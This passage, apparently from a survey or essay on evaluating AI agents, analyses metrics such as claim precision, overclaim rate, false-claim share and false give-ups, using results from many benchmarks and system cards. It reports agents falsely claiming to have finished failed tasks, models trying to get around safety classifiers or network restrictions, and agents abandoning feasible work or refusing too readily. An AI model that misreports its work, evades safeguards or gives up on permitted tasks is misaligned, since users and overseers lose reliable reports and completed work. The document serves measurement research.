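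El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a classifier can achieve zero risk by rejecting everything, so they evaluate risk and coverage together. A developer might set a maximum error rate of 2% and look for the highest coverage within that limit. Classifiers often produce a confidence score, and varying the cut-off gives a curve of risk against coverage. An agent that reports only "done" or "failed" gives a single point. To draw a curve for it, researchers would need its confidence in each claim.

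A success rate over all runs can't replace the pair. In *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026), agents in a simulated room had to discover their own body colour from a mirror and go to the cube of the same colour. An agent can end its run with a "done" action, but the success rate also includes runs without that action, which are scored by the agent's last choice. Completion-conditioned success, the name for claim precision in work on agents with bodies, would include only the runs that end in "done". In Bai and colleagues' work on robot-arm agents, this rate is 74.0% for Claude Code and 78.2% for Codex, about four and six points above their overall success rates. The gaps are small because both agents claim completion in more than nine runs out of ten.

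### Two forerunners from 2024

In 2024, evaluations of web agents and question-answering models already measured both how often a system answered and how good its answers were. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) contains 214 tasks that take a person several minutes of browsing, such as finding an early fitness class near a given place. Because systems sometimes gave no answer, the paper reports the answer rate and precision, which it defines as the average score of the answers given. Answers can earn partial credit, so this precision isn't exactly the share of correct answers. Multiplying it by the answer rate gives accuracy over all tasks.

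| System, built on GPT-4 Turbo | Answer rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, an existing web agent | 15.5% | 26.3% | 4.1% |
| SPA, their own web agent | 35.9% | 30.9% | 11.1% |
| Model without web access, given one worked example | 89.5% | 24.8% | 22.2% |
| SPA, with the model as a fallback | 91.7% | 27.5% | 25.2% |

SPA beats SeeAct on both answer rate and precision, so it is better no matter how harmful a wrong answer is. The model without web access has twice SPA's accuracy, but only because it answers far more often. When Yoran and colleagues let that model answer wherever SPA had declined, the extra answers averaged a score of about 25%. They raised accuracy and lowered precision, so whether they were worth having depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Accuracy alone doesn't show this tradeoff. For example, the AssistantBench table in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*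 (2025) gives accuracy and cost on a 33-task subset, where o3 has the best accuracy at 38.8%. A reader can't tell from those two columns how often each system answered.

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) made the same split for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Correct given attempted" corresponds to claim precision, and "overall correct" is the share of all questions answered correctly. Claude 3 Opus attempted only 60.4% of the questions and was right on 38.8% of those, while GPT-4o attempted 99.0% and was right on 38.0%. As with the two browser agents, the model that attempted less was hardly more accurate on what it did attempt.

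It is tempting to combine the two numbers into one. Wei and colleagues calculate an F-score, the harmonic mean of overall correct and correct given attempted, and warn that it rewards guessing. The reason is easier to see in a simpler form of the score:

F = 2 × correct answers / (attempted questions + all questions)

An extra guess with a chance r of being right adds an average of 2r to the F-score's numerator and 1 to its denominator, so it raises the score on average whenever r is greater than F/2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F-score of 35.0%, so it would have gained from any guess with a better than 17.5% chance of being right, even though 44.5% of its attempted answers were correct.

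Wei and colleagues propose an alternative score with an explicit penalty for errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, a question not attempted earns 0, and an incorrect answer loses p points. The total is positive only if the share of attempts that are correct is above p/(p + 1), which is 90% at p = 9. The best of their eight models, o1-preview, was right on 47.0% of its attempts and would have scored below zero even at p = 1. Choosing p, much like choosing L, depends on how harmful the user considers errors, so no single value in a benchmark can suit every user.

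### Claiming only on easy tasks

One objection to precision is that an agent could score well by reporting success only on easy tasks and admitting failure on everything else.

For the user, though, those claims really are reliable. Holding back doubtful answers is the purpose of a reject option, and El-Yaniv and Wiener give medical diagnosis as a field where it can be valuable. The cost is that the user gets less finished work, and coverage measures that loss. Consider two agents that each attempt the same 100 tasks:

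| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 90 | 20 |
| True claims | 72 | 19 |
| Claim precision | 80% | 95% |

Suppose the user takes 30 minutes to do by hand each task an agent leaves undone. Acting on a false claim adds two hours, and a check takes 10 minutes, so the threshold V/L is 8.3%. Because 20% of A's claims are false, the user should check them all, but can accept B's unchecked. With A, the user spends 15 hours on checks and 14 on the 28 tasks left over, a total of 29 hours. With B, the one false claim adds two hours to the 40.5 spent on the 81 tasks left over, a total of 42.5 hours. Doing everything by hand would take 50 hours, so A saves the user more time than B despite its lower precision.

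If each check takes 20 minutes instead, A's claims still need checking and its total rises to 44 hours, so B becomes the better choice. Precision and coverage aren't enough to choose between the agents, because the choice also depends on how much of the user's time checking and mistakes take.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to compare systems that trade off risk and coverage differently. A tester can set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. An agent that is accurate only on easy tasks does poorly on both, because it has little coverage at low risk and can reach more only by taking on harder tasks, where it is often wrong. Both comparisons require a way to vary how readily an agent claims a task is done, such as a confidence score with an adjustable cut-off.

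With only one point per agent, the comparison is clear if one agent is at least as good on both numbers. On the altered websites, Gemini 3.1 Pro made many more claims than Claude Opus 4.7 at about the same precision. A user who depends on claims would get more correct ones from Gemini, despite its much higher overclaim rate.

Coverage doesn't show which tasks the claims are about, so this part of the objection still holds. A user who has only hard tasks will find that fewer claims are true than the benchmark average suggests. In BreakingWeb, every agent passed between 2% and 11% of its altered runs on the site modelled on Reddit, while the stronger ones passed 30% to 64% on the booking, education and patient sites. Four of the text-based agents declared almost every run finished, so close to nine in ten or more of their claims on the Reddit site must have been false. Someone who wants an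 agent to manage forum posts should use that figure for q, even if the average over all seven sites is much lower.

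## The case for counting over all runs

A company that assigns an agent a thousand tasks needs to know how much trouble the agent's false claims will cause in total. The most direct measure is the share of all runs that end in a false claim. At the rates in the desktop audit by Kumar and colleagues, a thousand tasks would produce about 177 false claims from the pipeline and 327 from UI-TARS. If each one wastes 20 minutes, the company loses 59 hours with the pipeline and 109 with UI-TARS.

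If a user acts on every claim unchecked, and a false one costs L on average, then

expected harm per task assigned = false-claim share × L

The company can't calculate this figure from the overclaim rate without also knowing how often the agent fails, or from claim precision without knowing the claim rate.

The tester also chooses the number of runs in advance and can make it the same for every model, while the numbers of failures and claims depend on the agent and can become very small. In the delegation experiment by Smyth and colleagues, for example, one of Claude Opus 5's misleading rates rests on only six runs. An agent that never failed would have no overclaim rate, and one that never claimed completion would have no claim precision, but both would have a false-claim share of zero.

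All-run shares are also easy to combine. If 80% of a company's tasks are email and 20% are spreadsheets, its overall false-claim share is 80% of the share for email plus 20% of the share for spreadsheets. To combine the two overclaim rates, the company would have to weight them by the number of failures in each kind of work.

### How the three rates fit together

A run ends in a false claim only if the agent fails and also claims completion. Let F be the number of verified failures, C the number of completion claims, d the number of false claims and n the number of runs. Then

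d/n = (F/n) × (d/F) = (C/n) × (d/C)

Since F/n is the failure rate and d/C is the false share of claims, this is the identity used earlier to check published figures:

false-claim share = (1 − base rate) × overclaim rate = claim rate × (1 − claim precision)

Both products give the right result for the two desktop agents:

| | Pipeline | UI-TARS |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate × overclaim rate | 19.7% × 90.1% = 17.7% | 68.7% × 47.6% = 32.7% |
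| Claim rate × false share of claims | 91.7% × 19.3% = 17.7% | 59.3% × 55.1% = 32.7% |

The false-claim share ranks these two agents in the same order as claim precision, but the two rankings sometimes differ. On Yin and colleagues' altered websites, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same claim precision. But about 54% of all Gemini's runs ended in a false claim, compared with about 36% of Opus's, because Opus declared fewer runs finished.

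Opus also makes fewer true claims than Gemini, about 29 per 100 tasks compared with 45. An agent that never claimed completion would have a false-claim share of zero, so evaluations should also report the share of runs that end in a true claim.

### File reviews over all runs

Changing the denominator changes the models' ranking in the file reviews of Smyth and colleagues. The table gives explicit false claims of a complete review for five of the twelve models.

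| Model | Incomplete reviews | False claims, share of all runs | False claims, share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44% | 56.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 55.0% |

Fable 5 was more likely than Sonnet 5 to make a false claim about an incomplete review. But Sonnet left 75 reviews incomplete and Fable only 53, so a user who assigned both the same work would get more false claims from Sonnet.

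Gemini has the highest all-run share of the twelve models, but only three models have a lower rate among incomplete reviews. Its all-run share has a different denominator because Gemini refused the three code reviews, and Smyth and colleagues left out those 60 runs. If they had counted the refusals as runs without a false claim, Gemini's share would have been 22%, and only Grok-4.6, at 8%, would have had a lower one. The denominator is the same for all models only if testers also count refused tasks.

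### Finishing a task and reporting it

Chen and colleagues, whose household agents must end each run with a report, also count over all runs. Their benchmark, VIGIL, dates from May 2026 and gives 20 models the same 1,000 episodes. There are 125 episodes in each of eight families, which range from clicking on a visible object to moving things around a house. Agents get no message saying whether an action worked, and their report must give a status, such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed". The benchmark has two scores:

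W = share of episodes in which the required state holds at the end

B = share of episodes in which it holds and the agent has ended with a matching report

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B have nearly equal W but differ widely on B, because Doubao correctly reported 92% of the tasks it completed and InternVL only 44%. The standard version of Qwen3-VL-32B reached the required state more often than the version that reasons at length before acting (39.2% against 30.7%). But the reasoning version had the higher B (26.4% against 18.9%), so a user who relies on reports would get more from it.

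The gap W − B covers only episodes in which the agent reached the required state, so it misses false claims made after a failure. Chen and colleagues warn against using it alone to measure unreliable reporting, because a small gap can come either from accurate reports or from an agent that readily reports success and completes few tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's gap of 4.1 percentage points is close to Doubao's 3.3, but Chen and colleagues single out Sonnet 4 for its many false reports. On the tasks where the agent first had to remove an obstacle, Sonnet 4 scored zero on both W and B, so its gap was also zero.

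Chen and colleagues also tried telling the agents whether their actions had worked. This raised W for most models, but reporting improved only in those whose reports already tended to match the state of the house.

### Reports made with a proof checker

Agents get much stronger feedback when they write proofs in Lean, a language for mathematics in which a small program checks every logical step. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 341 theorems from advanced mathematical sources. Each theorem came with a Lean statement and an informal proof. The agent had to write the formal proof, including any missing definitions and intermediate results, then report the task as solved or unsolved. A separate grader checked the proof in a fresh copy of the workspace.

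The agent's report matched the grader's verdict in 2,959 of the 2,969 runs with a recorded report, or 99.7%. All ten errors were false claims of success. Another 100 runs have no recorded report, nearly all of them from Claude Fable 5.

Access to Lean probably explains much of this accuracy. An agent can compile its proof before reporting, so it doesn't have to judge from memory or appearance whether the proof is correct. The grader also checks that the agent hasn't altered a fixed definition or used a forbidden axiom, so a compiled proof can still fail, but compiling tells the agent most of what the grader will find.

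On a subset of 72 tasks, Arnal and colleagues removed both tools for running Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved 4 tasks, compared with 43 or 44 with all its tools, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1, compared with 36 to 38. The agents needed Lean for most of their solutions. The comparison counts only solved tasks, so it doesn't establish how accurate the agents' reports would be without Lean.

High agreement doesn't always mean that an agent reports its failures. If an agent always gives a report and claims completion after every success, then

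agreement = 1 − (1 − base rate) × overclaim rate

An agent that fails one task in a hundred and always says "done" has an overclaim rate of 100%, yet it agrees with the verifier 99% of the time because failures are so rare. AutoformBench doesn't have this problem. Of its 3,069 runs, 1,369 failed, so an agent that always reported "solved" would have been right only 55% of the time. Ten of the failed runs ended in a false claim of success, an overclaim rate of 0.7%.

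The two measures can rank models differently even when the rates are this low. GPT-6 Astra made two false claims and Gemini 3.7 Flash made four, so Astra made false claims in a smaller share of all runs, 0.6% against 1.2%. But Astra failed only 60 tasks and Gemini failed 162, so Astra has the higher overclaim rate, 3.3% against 2.5%. With so few false claims, neither ordering is good evidence of a real difference between the models.

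### Generalized risk

Researchers who study classifiers that may decline to answer have debated the same choice. The risk that El-Yaniv and Wiener define is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which corresponds to 100% minus claim precision. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call this selective risk and propose another measure, generalized risk, which divides by all N inputs:

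generalized risk = (sum of the losses on accepted answers) / N = coverage × selective risk

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, generalized risk is the chance that an input leads to an answer that is both wrong and accepted. For agents, this is the false-claim share. The loss can vary with the error, so a tester could give a false report of selling stock more weight than a false report of sorting an email.

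Traub and colleagues think a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted needs the selective risk, because it applies to accepted diagnoses. They recommend generalized risk for a developer comparing whole systems, because it covers cases before anyone knows whether the system will accept them.

Their main argument concerns averages over many confidence cut-offs. Suppose a classifier answers ten questions, gets one wrong, and ranks its answers by confidence. The tester accepts only the most confident answer, then the top two, and so on up to all ten, and averages the risk over the ten steps.

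| Rank of the wrong answer | Average selective risk | Average generalized risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 29.3% | 10% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 9% |
| 9 | 2.1% | 2% |
| 10 (least confident) | 1.0% | 1% |

Moving the wrong answer from first to second place lowers the average selective risk by ten percentage points, while moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by about one. This is because a wrong answer in first place makes up 100% of the accepted answers at the first step and 50% at the second. Generalized risk always divides by ten, so moving the wrong answer down one place always lowers the average by the same amount. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets. The rankings changed substantially on five of them when they switched to average generalized risk.

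This argument about averages doesn't apply directly to agents that report only "done" or "failed", because they have no cut-off to vary, but the distinction between the two risks still applies. A user judging one claim needs the selective risk, while a company choosing an agent needs the generalized risk.

### What developers' system cards count

AI developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and its safety test results. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 cards and that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work in its GPT-5.6 card. The two companies' figures can have very different denominators.

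According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the Claude Fable 5 card on its blog, Anthropic asked models to summarize coding sessions in which tests failed and features were missing. Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries in 4.6% of cases, Opus 4.8 in 3.7% and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 65.2%. These figures resemble overclaim rates because every session contained failures.

OpenAI instead estimates how often a model would misbehave across ordinary work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that the highest figure in one of the GPT-5.6 card's charts, 0.00251, is a proportion of real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These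 flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so the comparison doesn't show how often either model falsely claims to have finished a task.

Even if the 4.6% and the quarter of a percent measured the same behaviour, they wouldn't show which model was more honest. A model that failed on 5% of its tasks and misreported 4.6% of those failures would make false reports on 0.23% of all tasks.

Anthropic's monitoring of real use has yet another denominator, "monitored completions". In the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of them. A completion is presumably a single model output rather than a finished task. An agent may produce hundreds of outputs during one task, so the rate per completion can be far lower than the rate per task. The figure also doesn't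 cover false claims about finished work.

Some studies report the share of incidents that are false claims, which doesn't measure how often agents make false claims. Yang and colleagues found that 235 (69.3%) of the unfaithful claims they identified in coding agents' reports overstated how far the task had succeeded. In one case, the agent pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done." The 69.3% figure shows that this kind of unfaithful claim is the most common, but not how often agents make it. Smyth and colleagues cite the same kind of figure from 20,574 coding sessions, where inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes, not of sessions.

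False completion claims can become a larger share of incidents even when an agent makes them no more often. Suppose an agent makes 20 false completion claims and commits 80 other violations in 1,000 sessions. Its developer then reduces the other violations to 20. False claims rise from 20% of incidents to 50%, but the agent still makes 20 of them per 1,000 sessions.

### Skill and candour in one number

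An agent can lower its false-claim share by getting better at the work, without becoming more honest about its failures. Anyone who wants to measure honesty will see this as a defect.

Traub and colleagues require the same property of any measure used to compare classifiers. In their view, the aim is to prevent unnoticed failures, which a system can do by making fewer errors or by catching more of the ones it makes. A good measure should therefore improve when either one improves and the other stays the same. The false-claim share does this as long as the agent sometimes fails and sometimes overclaims.

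For the desktop agents, the identity shows how far a lower overclaim rate would offset a higher failure rate. UI-TARS fails 68.7% of its tasks, so it would have to lower its overclaim rate from 47.6% to 25.8% to match the pipeline's false-claim share. If the pipeline overclaimed only as often as UI-TARS does now, its share would fall from 17.7% to 9.4%. A company that loses time to every false claim benefits equally from a one-point drop in this share whether the agent fails less often or overclaims less often when it fails.

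Misleading reports can become less common across all runs even as agents become less candid. In the delegation experiment by Smyth and colleagues, misleading reports fell from 46.0% to 30.5% of all runs when agents had to use subagents, although the agents became less likely to admit that a review was incomplete. Delegation is still the better choice for a user who wants fewer misleading reports.

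## The case for counting false give-ups

An agent that reports failure more often lowers its overclaim rate and its false-claim share, even if it could have finished some of the tasks it abandons. Its claim precision also rises if it abandons the tasks it is least sure of. Developers who choose or train agents by their false claims alone therefore risk getting agents that give up too easily.

Suppose an agent has a chance p of finishing a task if it carries on, but can't tell afterwards whether it succeeded, so it will say "done" either way. If only false claims count against it, it does best to stop whenever p is below 100%. The user's interests are different. Let G be the cost of doing an unfinished task by hand, with L again the cost of acting on a false claim. Stopping costs G. Carrying on costs nothing if the agent succeeds and G + L if it fails, so carrying on is better on average when

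(1 − p)(G + L) < G, or equivalently p > L/(G + L)

If the manual work takes 30 minutes and a false claim wastes two more hours, the agent should carry on whenever its chance of success is above 80%. Counting only false claims is the same as setting G, the time lost to a false give-up, to zero, which raises the threshold to 100%.

A false give-up usually does less harm than a false claim, because the user knows at once that the task isn't done. It should therefore get less weight, but it shouldn't be ignored. An agent's incentive to give up also depends on how well it can judge its own work. An agent that always recognized its failures could attempt every task and report failure only when it had failed.

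### Wrong about the run or wrong about the task

If an agent sends an email and then reports that it couldn't, it has made an underclaim. Its report is wrong about the run, and the verifier's verdict is enough to show this.

Now suppose the agent meets an error page, stops, and reports that it can't send the email, although a second try would have worked. This is a false give-up. The report is right about the run, because no email went out, but wrong about the task. Both errors could be called false negatives, but to detect a false give-up, an analyst also has to know whether the task was feasible. The table of outcomes therefore needs a separate row for impossible tasks:

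| | Completion claim | Failure report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible task, verified success | True claim | Underclaim | Unreported success |
| Feasible task, verified failure | False claim | False give-up | Silent failure |
| Impossible task | False claim | Correct refusal | Silent failure |

The earlier formula for the false-give-up rate, (b + e)/n on feasible tasks, includes underclaims. An analyst who wants to separate the two errors should use e/n.

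The false give-up cell also includes runs that the overclaim rate treats as honest. An agent that tries a feasible task, fails, and reports the failure has told the user the truth but left feasible work undone. The agent's wording sometimes distinguishes an honest report from a false one, because "I didn't manage it" can be true when "this can't be done" is false. But if the agent has only one action for reporting failure, the record doesn't show which it meant.

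Not every early stop is a give-up in this sense. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, a 2026 study of agents on research tasks, describes a run in which qwen3.7-max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It calls this giving up because the agent had written a hypothesis but no experiment code. But the agent's last message was "Ready for your next instruction", which reports neither success nor failure. Agents can also stop early and claim success. Among the household agents that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, between 65% and 88% of each model's false success reports came before the agent had made any measurable progress.

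### Three denominators

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, of which 80 are feasible and 20 impossible. It gives up on 30 of them, 18 impossible and 12 feasible. Researchers then run it several more times on the feasible tasks. In these reruns it solves 50 of the 80 at least once, including 5 of the 12 it first gave up on.

| Denominator | False-give-up figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| All feasible tasks | 12/80 = 15% | How much feasible work the agent abandons |
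| All give-ups | 12/30 = 40% | How often a give-up is wrong |
| Tasks the agent solves on other attempts | 5/50 = 10% | How often it abandons work it is able to do |

Dividing false give-ups by all feasible tasks shows how often users lose out because the agent gave up, but it doesn't account for the agent's ability. An agent that can't do a task and admits it gets the same score as one that didn't try.

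Dividing false give-ups by all give-ups shows a user how far to trust an agent's report that a task can't be done. This rate is the counterpart of claim precision, and it depends heavily on how many tasks are impossible. If the benchmark had only 10 impossible tasks and the agent gave up on 9 of them, 12 of its 21 give-ups would be wrong, or 57%, even though its behavior on the feasible tasks was unchanged.

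Dividing by the number of tasks that the agent solves on other attempts comes closest to measuring giving up rather than lack of skill. It also takes the most compute, because it requires repeated runs, and the result depends on how many runs are made. A task that the agent solves once in ten tries counts as much as one it solves nine times.

*Drift-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle faulty instructions, includes two runs of the same task in which an agent called a software service and got the reply "No result found". In one run, the agent moved on to the next part of the task and eventually succeeded. In the other, it could also ask the user for clarification, but it gave up immediately without asking, even though the first run shows it could do the task. The option to ask may have made the agent more likely to give up, as *Drift-Bench* suggests, but a single pair of runs can't rule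 out chance.

### Telling agents that a task may be impossible

*WebArena* (2023) provides much stronger evidence that instructions affect whether agents give up. It is a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of shopping sites, forums and similar services. A few of the tasks are impossible. One asks for a shop's contact number, which the shop's website doesn't give, so the agent should answer that the information isn't available.

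The standard instructions told agents to stop if they believed a task was impossible. Under these instructions, GPT-4 wrongly rejected 54.9% of the feasible tasks. The researchers then removed the sentence about impossible tasks and ran GPT-4 again, with step-by-step reasoning in both cases:

| Instructions to GPT-4 | Success, all tasks | Success, feasible tasks | Success, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
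| Stop if the task seems impossible | 11.70% | 8.63% | 77.78% |
| No mention of impossible tasks | 14.41% | 13.02% | 44.44% |

These percentages imply that 776 of the tasks were feasible and 36 impossible. With the original instructions, GPT-4 therefore rejected about 426 feasible tasks and recognized 28 impossible ones, so about 94% of its rejections were wrong. With the sentence removed, it got 34 more feasible tasks right and 12 fewer impossible ones.

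GPT-4 would have failed most of the 426 tasks anyway, since it solved only 101 feasible tasks without the sentence. But with the sentence, it failed at least 34 of those 101. That is a large loss for a model that solved so few tasks, even though it may have failed some of the 34 for reasons other than giving up, or because results vary between runs.

The trade-off isn't inevitable. With the sentence, GPT-3.5, also reasoning step by step, solved slightly more of the feasible tasks (6.44%, up from 6.06%) and recognized many more of the impossible ones (58.33%, up from 8.33%). People who received largely the same guidelines completed 77.30% of the feasible tasks they tried and recognized every impossible one. The models are several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how often current agents give up. They also measure the effect of an instruction rather than of training against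 false claims.

### Where a correct refusal belongs

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the desktop benchmark that Kumar and colleagues used for their two agents, also includes impossible tasks. Of its 369 tasks, 30 ask for features that the software has dropped or never had. An agent gets full marks on these 30 tasks if it declares failure, and no marks if it declares failure on any other task.

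An agent that declared failure immediately on every task would score 30/369, or 8.1%. In 2024, that score would have beaten 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested. They also reported that Gemini-Pro, working from screenshots alone, declared failure too readily and got undeserved credit on impossible tasks. A single success rate can therefore reward the behaviour that the false-give-up rate is meant to detect.

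Kumar and colleagues' pipeline shows that an agent can refuse impossible tasks without abandoning feasible ones. Before the pipeline changes anything, its feasibility gate inspects the machine and searches the web to decide whether the task is possible. The gate refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks in their set and none of the 334 feasible ones. A correct refusal cost $0.007 on average, compared with $0.369 for an impossible task that the gate let through. There were no false refusals partly because the pipeline treats a task as feasible when the gate uses up its 20 turns without reaching a verdict, which happened on 14 tasks.

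The 20 refusals are awkward for the six-cell table because they almost certainly belong to the 23 successes that the pipeline never claimed. A separate row for impossible tasks gives:

| Pipeline | Completion claim | Failure report | No report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible task, verified success | 267 | 0 | 3 | 270 |
| Feasible task, verified failure | 57 | 0 | 7 | 64 |
| Impossible task | 7 | 20 | 0 | 27 |

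The rates change considerably with the treatment of the refusals:

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Successes with a claim | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without a claim | 267/290 = 92.1% | 64/71 = 90.1% |
| Failures with a failure report | 267/270 = 98.9% | 64/91 = 70.3% |
| Separate row for impossible tasks | 267/270 = 98.9% | 57/64 = 89.1% |

Counting the refusals as successes without a claim makes it look as if the pipeline finished 23 tasks without reporting them, but in 20 of those cases there was nothing to finish. If an analyst also treats a refusal as a failure report, all 20 correct refusals become underclaims, and the pipeline's underclaim rate is 6.9%.

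Moving the refusals to the failure row causes the opposite problem, because it lowers the overclaim rate by about 20 percentage points even though the pipeline still claims success on nearly nine in ten of the feasible tasks it fails. With a separate row for refusals, the success and overclaim rates cover only feasible tasks, and the likelihood ratio of a claim moves from 1.02 to about 1.11. The gate's 20 out of 27 then appears as a separate result.

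### Tasks with a tool removed

Thirty impossible tasks are too few for a precise comparison of agents, and writing more by hand is slow. In May 2026, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, presented an automatic method called FeasiGen. It starts from solvable tasks in which the agent has a fixed list of tools, such as functions for looking up an order or making a payment. Three models attempt each task, and the method finds the tools that all the successful attempts have in common. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of tools that the three models used, and T is the full list, then

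critical tools C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃

tools left to the agent = T without C

For instance, if every successful attempt at a purchase used the payment tool, removing that tool should make the purchase impossible. The method produced 1,036 impossible tasks from 2,327 original tasks in four datasets.

The method can fail when another tool can do the job of the one removed. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 268, or 94.7%, were impossible. In 8 of the other 15, a substitute remained. One task no longer included a dictionary but still had an encyclopedia and a search engine.

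Cheng and colleagues told nine models to judge each task first, to reply "STOP" if a required tool was missing, and not to use their own knowledge in its place. Their main measure is the false-continue rate, the share of impossible tasks on which the agent carries on. Averaged over the four datasets, this rate ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Carrying on used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as stopping.

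But the false-continue rate shares a weakness with measures of false claims, because an agent that always replies "STOP" gets a perfect 0%. The study has no separate rate for false stops on feasible tasks. Its success rate and a combined score both count these stops as failures, together with failed attempts.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B had the two lowest false-continue rates, 23.5% and 24.3%, but also the two lowest success rates on the original tasks, 51.1% and 50.1%. The other seven models succeeded on 56.5% to 59.6%. The two models may have stopped more readily on every kind of task, or they may have been worse at doing the tasks. Counting their false stops would help show which explanation is right.

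The problem is more serious for the study's pairs of models, in which one model plans and the other carries out the plan. The best pair had a false-continue rate of 2.6%, but Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on impossible tasks. For the combined score, they used the second model's success rate on feasible tasks when it worked alone, so a planner's false stops could not affect the result. By the same calculation, a planner that refused every task, paired with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would score about 75.6%, compared with 67.9% for the best real pairs.

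### Impossible tasks that models completed

Cheng and colleagues also report that models correctly completed many of the tasks labelled impossible, from 223 for GPT-5.5 to 678 for Qwen3.5-9B. These totals are doubtful. For GPT-5.5 on one dataset, the false-continue rate is 23.8% of 445 tasks, or 106, which is also the reported number of correct completions. The other entries match too. Either every continued run succeeded, or the table counts all continued runs, including failures. The second explanation is more likely because the study counts all continued runs as failures in its token figures.

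Some of these runs may still have been real completions. Cheng and colleagues read 100 of them and found that in 91 the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that models had memorized answers from the public datasets.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) provides better evidence that models can do this. The study gave agents a search tool for Wikipedia, removed every passage that could answer a given question, and confirmed that none of the passages returned to the agents contained the answer. When the tool reported that it had found nothing reliable, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 still answered 39% of these questions correctly, so they must have answered from memory.

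A task can be impossible with the tools provided but possible for a model that can answer from memory. If the instructions forbid this, a correct answer from memory breaks the rules, but the user still has a correct answer. Testers should check the results of such runs before counting their completion claims as false, and should state whether "feasible" means feasible by any route or only by the permitted one.

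Chandradevan and colleagues also avoid FeasiGen's one-sided measurement. They tested several detectors that decide when a tool should refuse to return results. They limited how often a detector could refuse on answerable questions, then measured how many unanswerable ones it caught. With a limit of 5%, one detector refused on 26% of the unanswerable questions in one dataset and 39% in the other. Doubling the limit to 10% raised these figures to 46% and 61%. A stricter detector, which was a language model, reached 61% and 71%, but it also refused on 28% and 36% of the answerable questions. When an agent obeyed the tool, each of those false refusals left the user without an answer.

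## Does a difference in success rate make the rates incomparable?

Kumar and colleagues audited two desktop agents with very different success rates, 80.3% for the pipeline and 31.3% for UI-TARS. A comparison meant to help users decide whether to trust a claim should include that difference, since an agent that succeeds more often makes more true claims. Comparing how honestly the agents report requires removing the effect of their success rates. Bayes' rule does this by separating the part of claim precision that comes from the success rate from the part that comes from the reporting.

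### Claim precision by Bayes' rule

Let s be the base rate, h the share of successes after which the agent claims completion, and o the overclaim rate. Out of all runs, a share s × h end in a true claim and a share (1 − s) × o end in a false one, so

claim precision = s × h / [s × h + (1 − s) × o]

An agent that always says "done" has h = o = 100%, so the formula gives a claim precision equal to its success rate, s. The same is true of any agent that says "done" equally often after successes and failures, because its claims carry no information about the outcome.

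The rule is easier to use with odds. If an agent succeeds four times for every failure, its odds of success are 4. Dividing true claims by false ones gives

odds that a claim is true = odds of success × (h / o)

The last factor, the likelihood ratio of a claim, depends only on how the agent reports, while the odds of success depend only on how well the agent does the work.

The pipeline has 290 successes and 71 failures, so the odds of success are 4.08. It claims completion after 267 of the successes and 64 of the failures, so the likelihood ratio is 92.1% / 90.1%, or about 1.02. That raises the odds to 4.17, which corresponds to a claim precision of 80.7%. A user who knew the success rate would already have put the probability of success at 80.3% before hearing the claim.

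For UI-TARS, the odds of success are 113 to 248, or 0.46. It claims completion after 96 of the 113 successes and 118 of the 248 failures, a likelihood ratio of about 1.79. A claim of completion therefore raises the probability of success from 31.3% to 44.9%. The pipeline's claims are true more often, but UI-TARS's claims give the user much more information than its success rate alone.

### The agents at a common success rate

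To compare the reporting alone, an analyst can keep each agent's h and o and put the same success rate into the formula for both. The result is a standardised precision:

| Assumed success rate | Pipeline | UI-TARS |
|---|---|---|
| 31.3% (UI-TARS's own) | 31.8% | 44.9% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| 80.3% (the pipeline's own) | 80.7% | 87.9% |

If UI-TARS and the pipeline had the same success rate, whatever that rate was, UI-TARS would have the higher claim precision. The pipeline ranked higher in the original comparison only because it succeeds more often.

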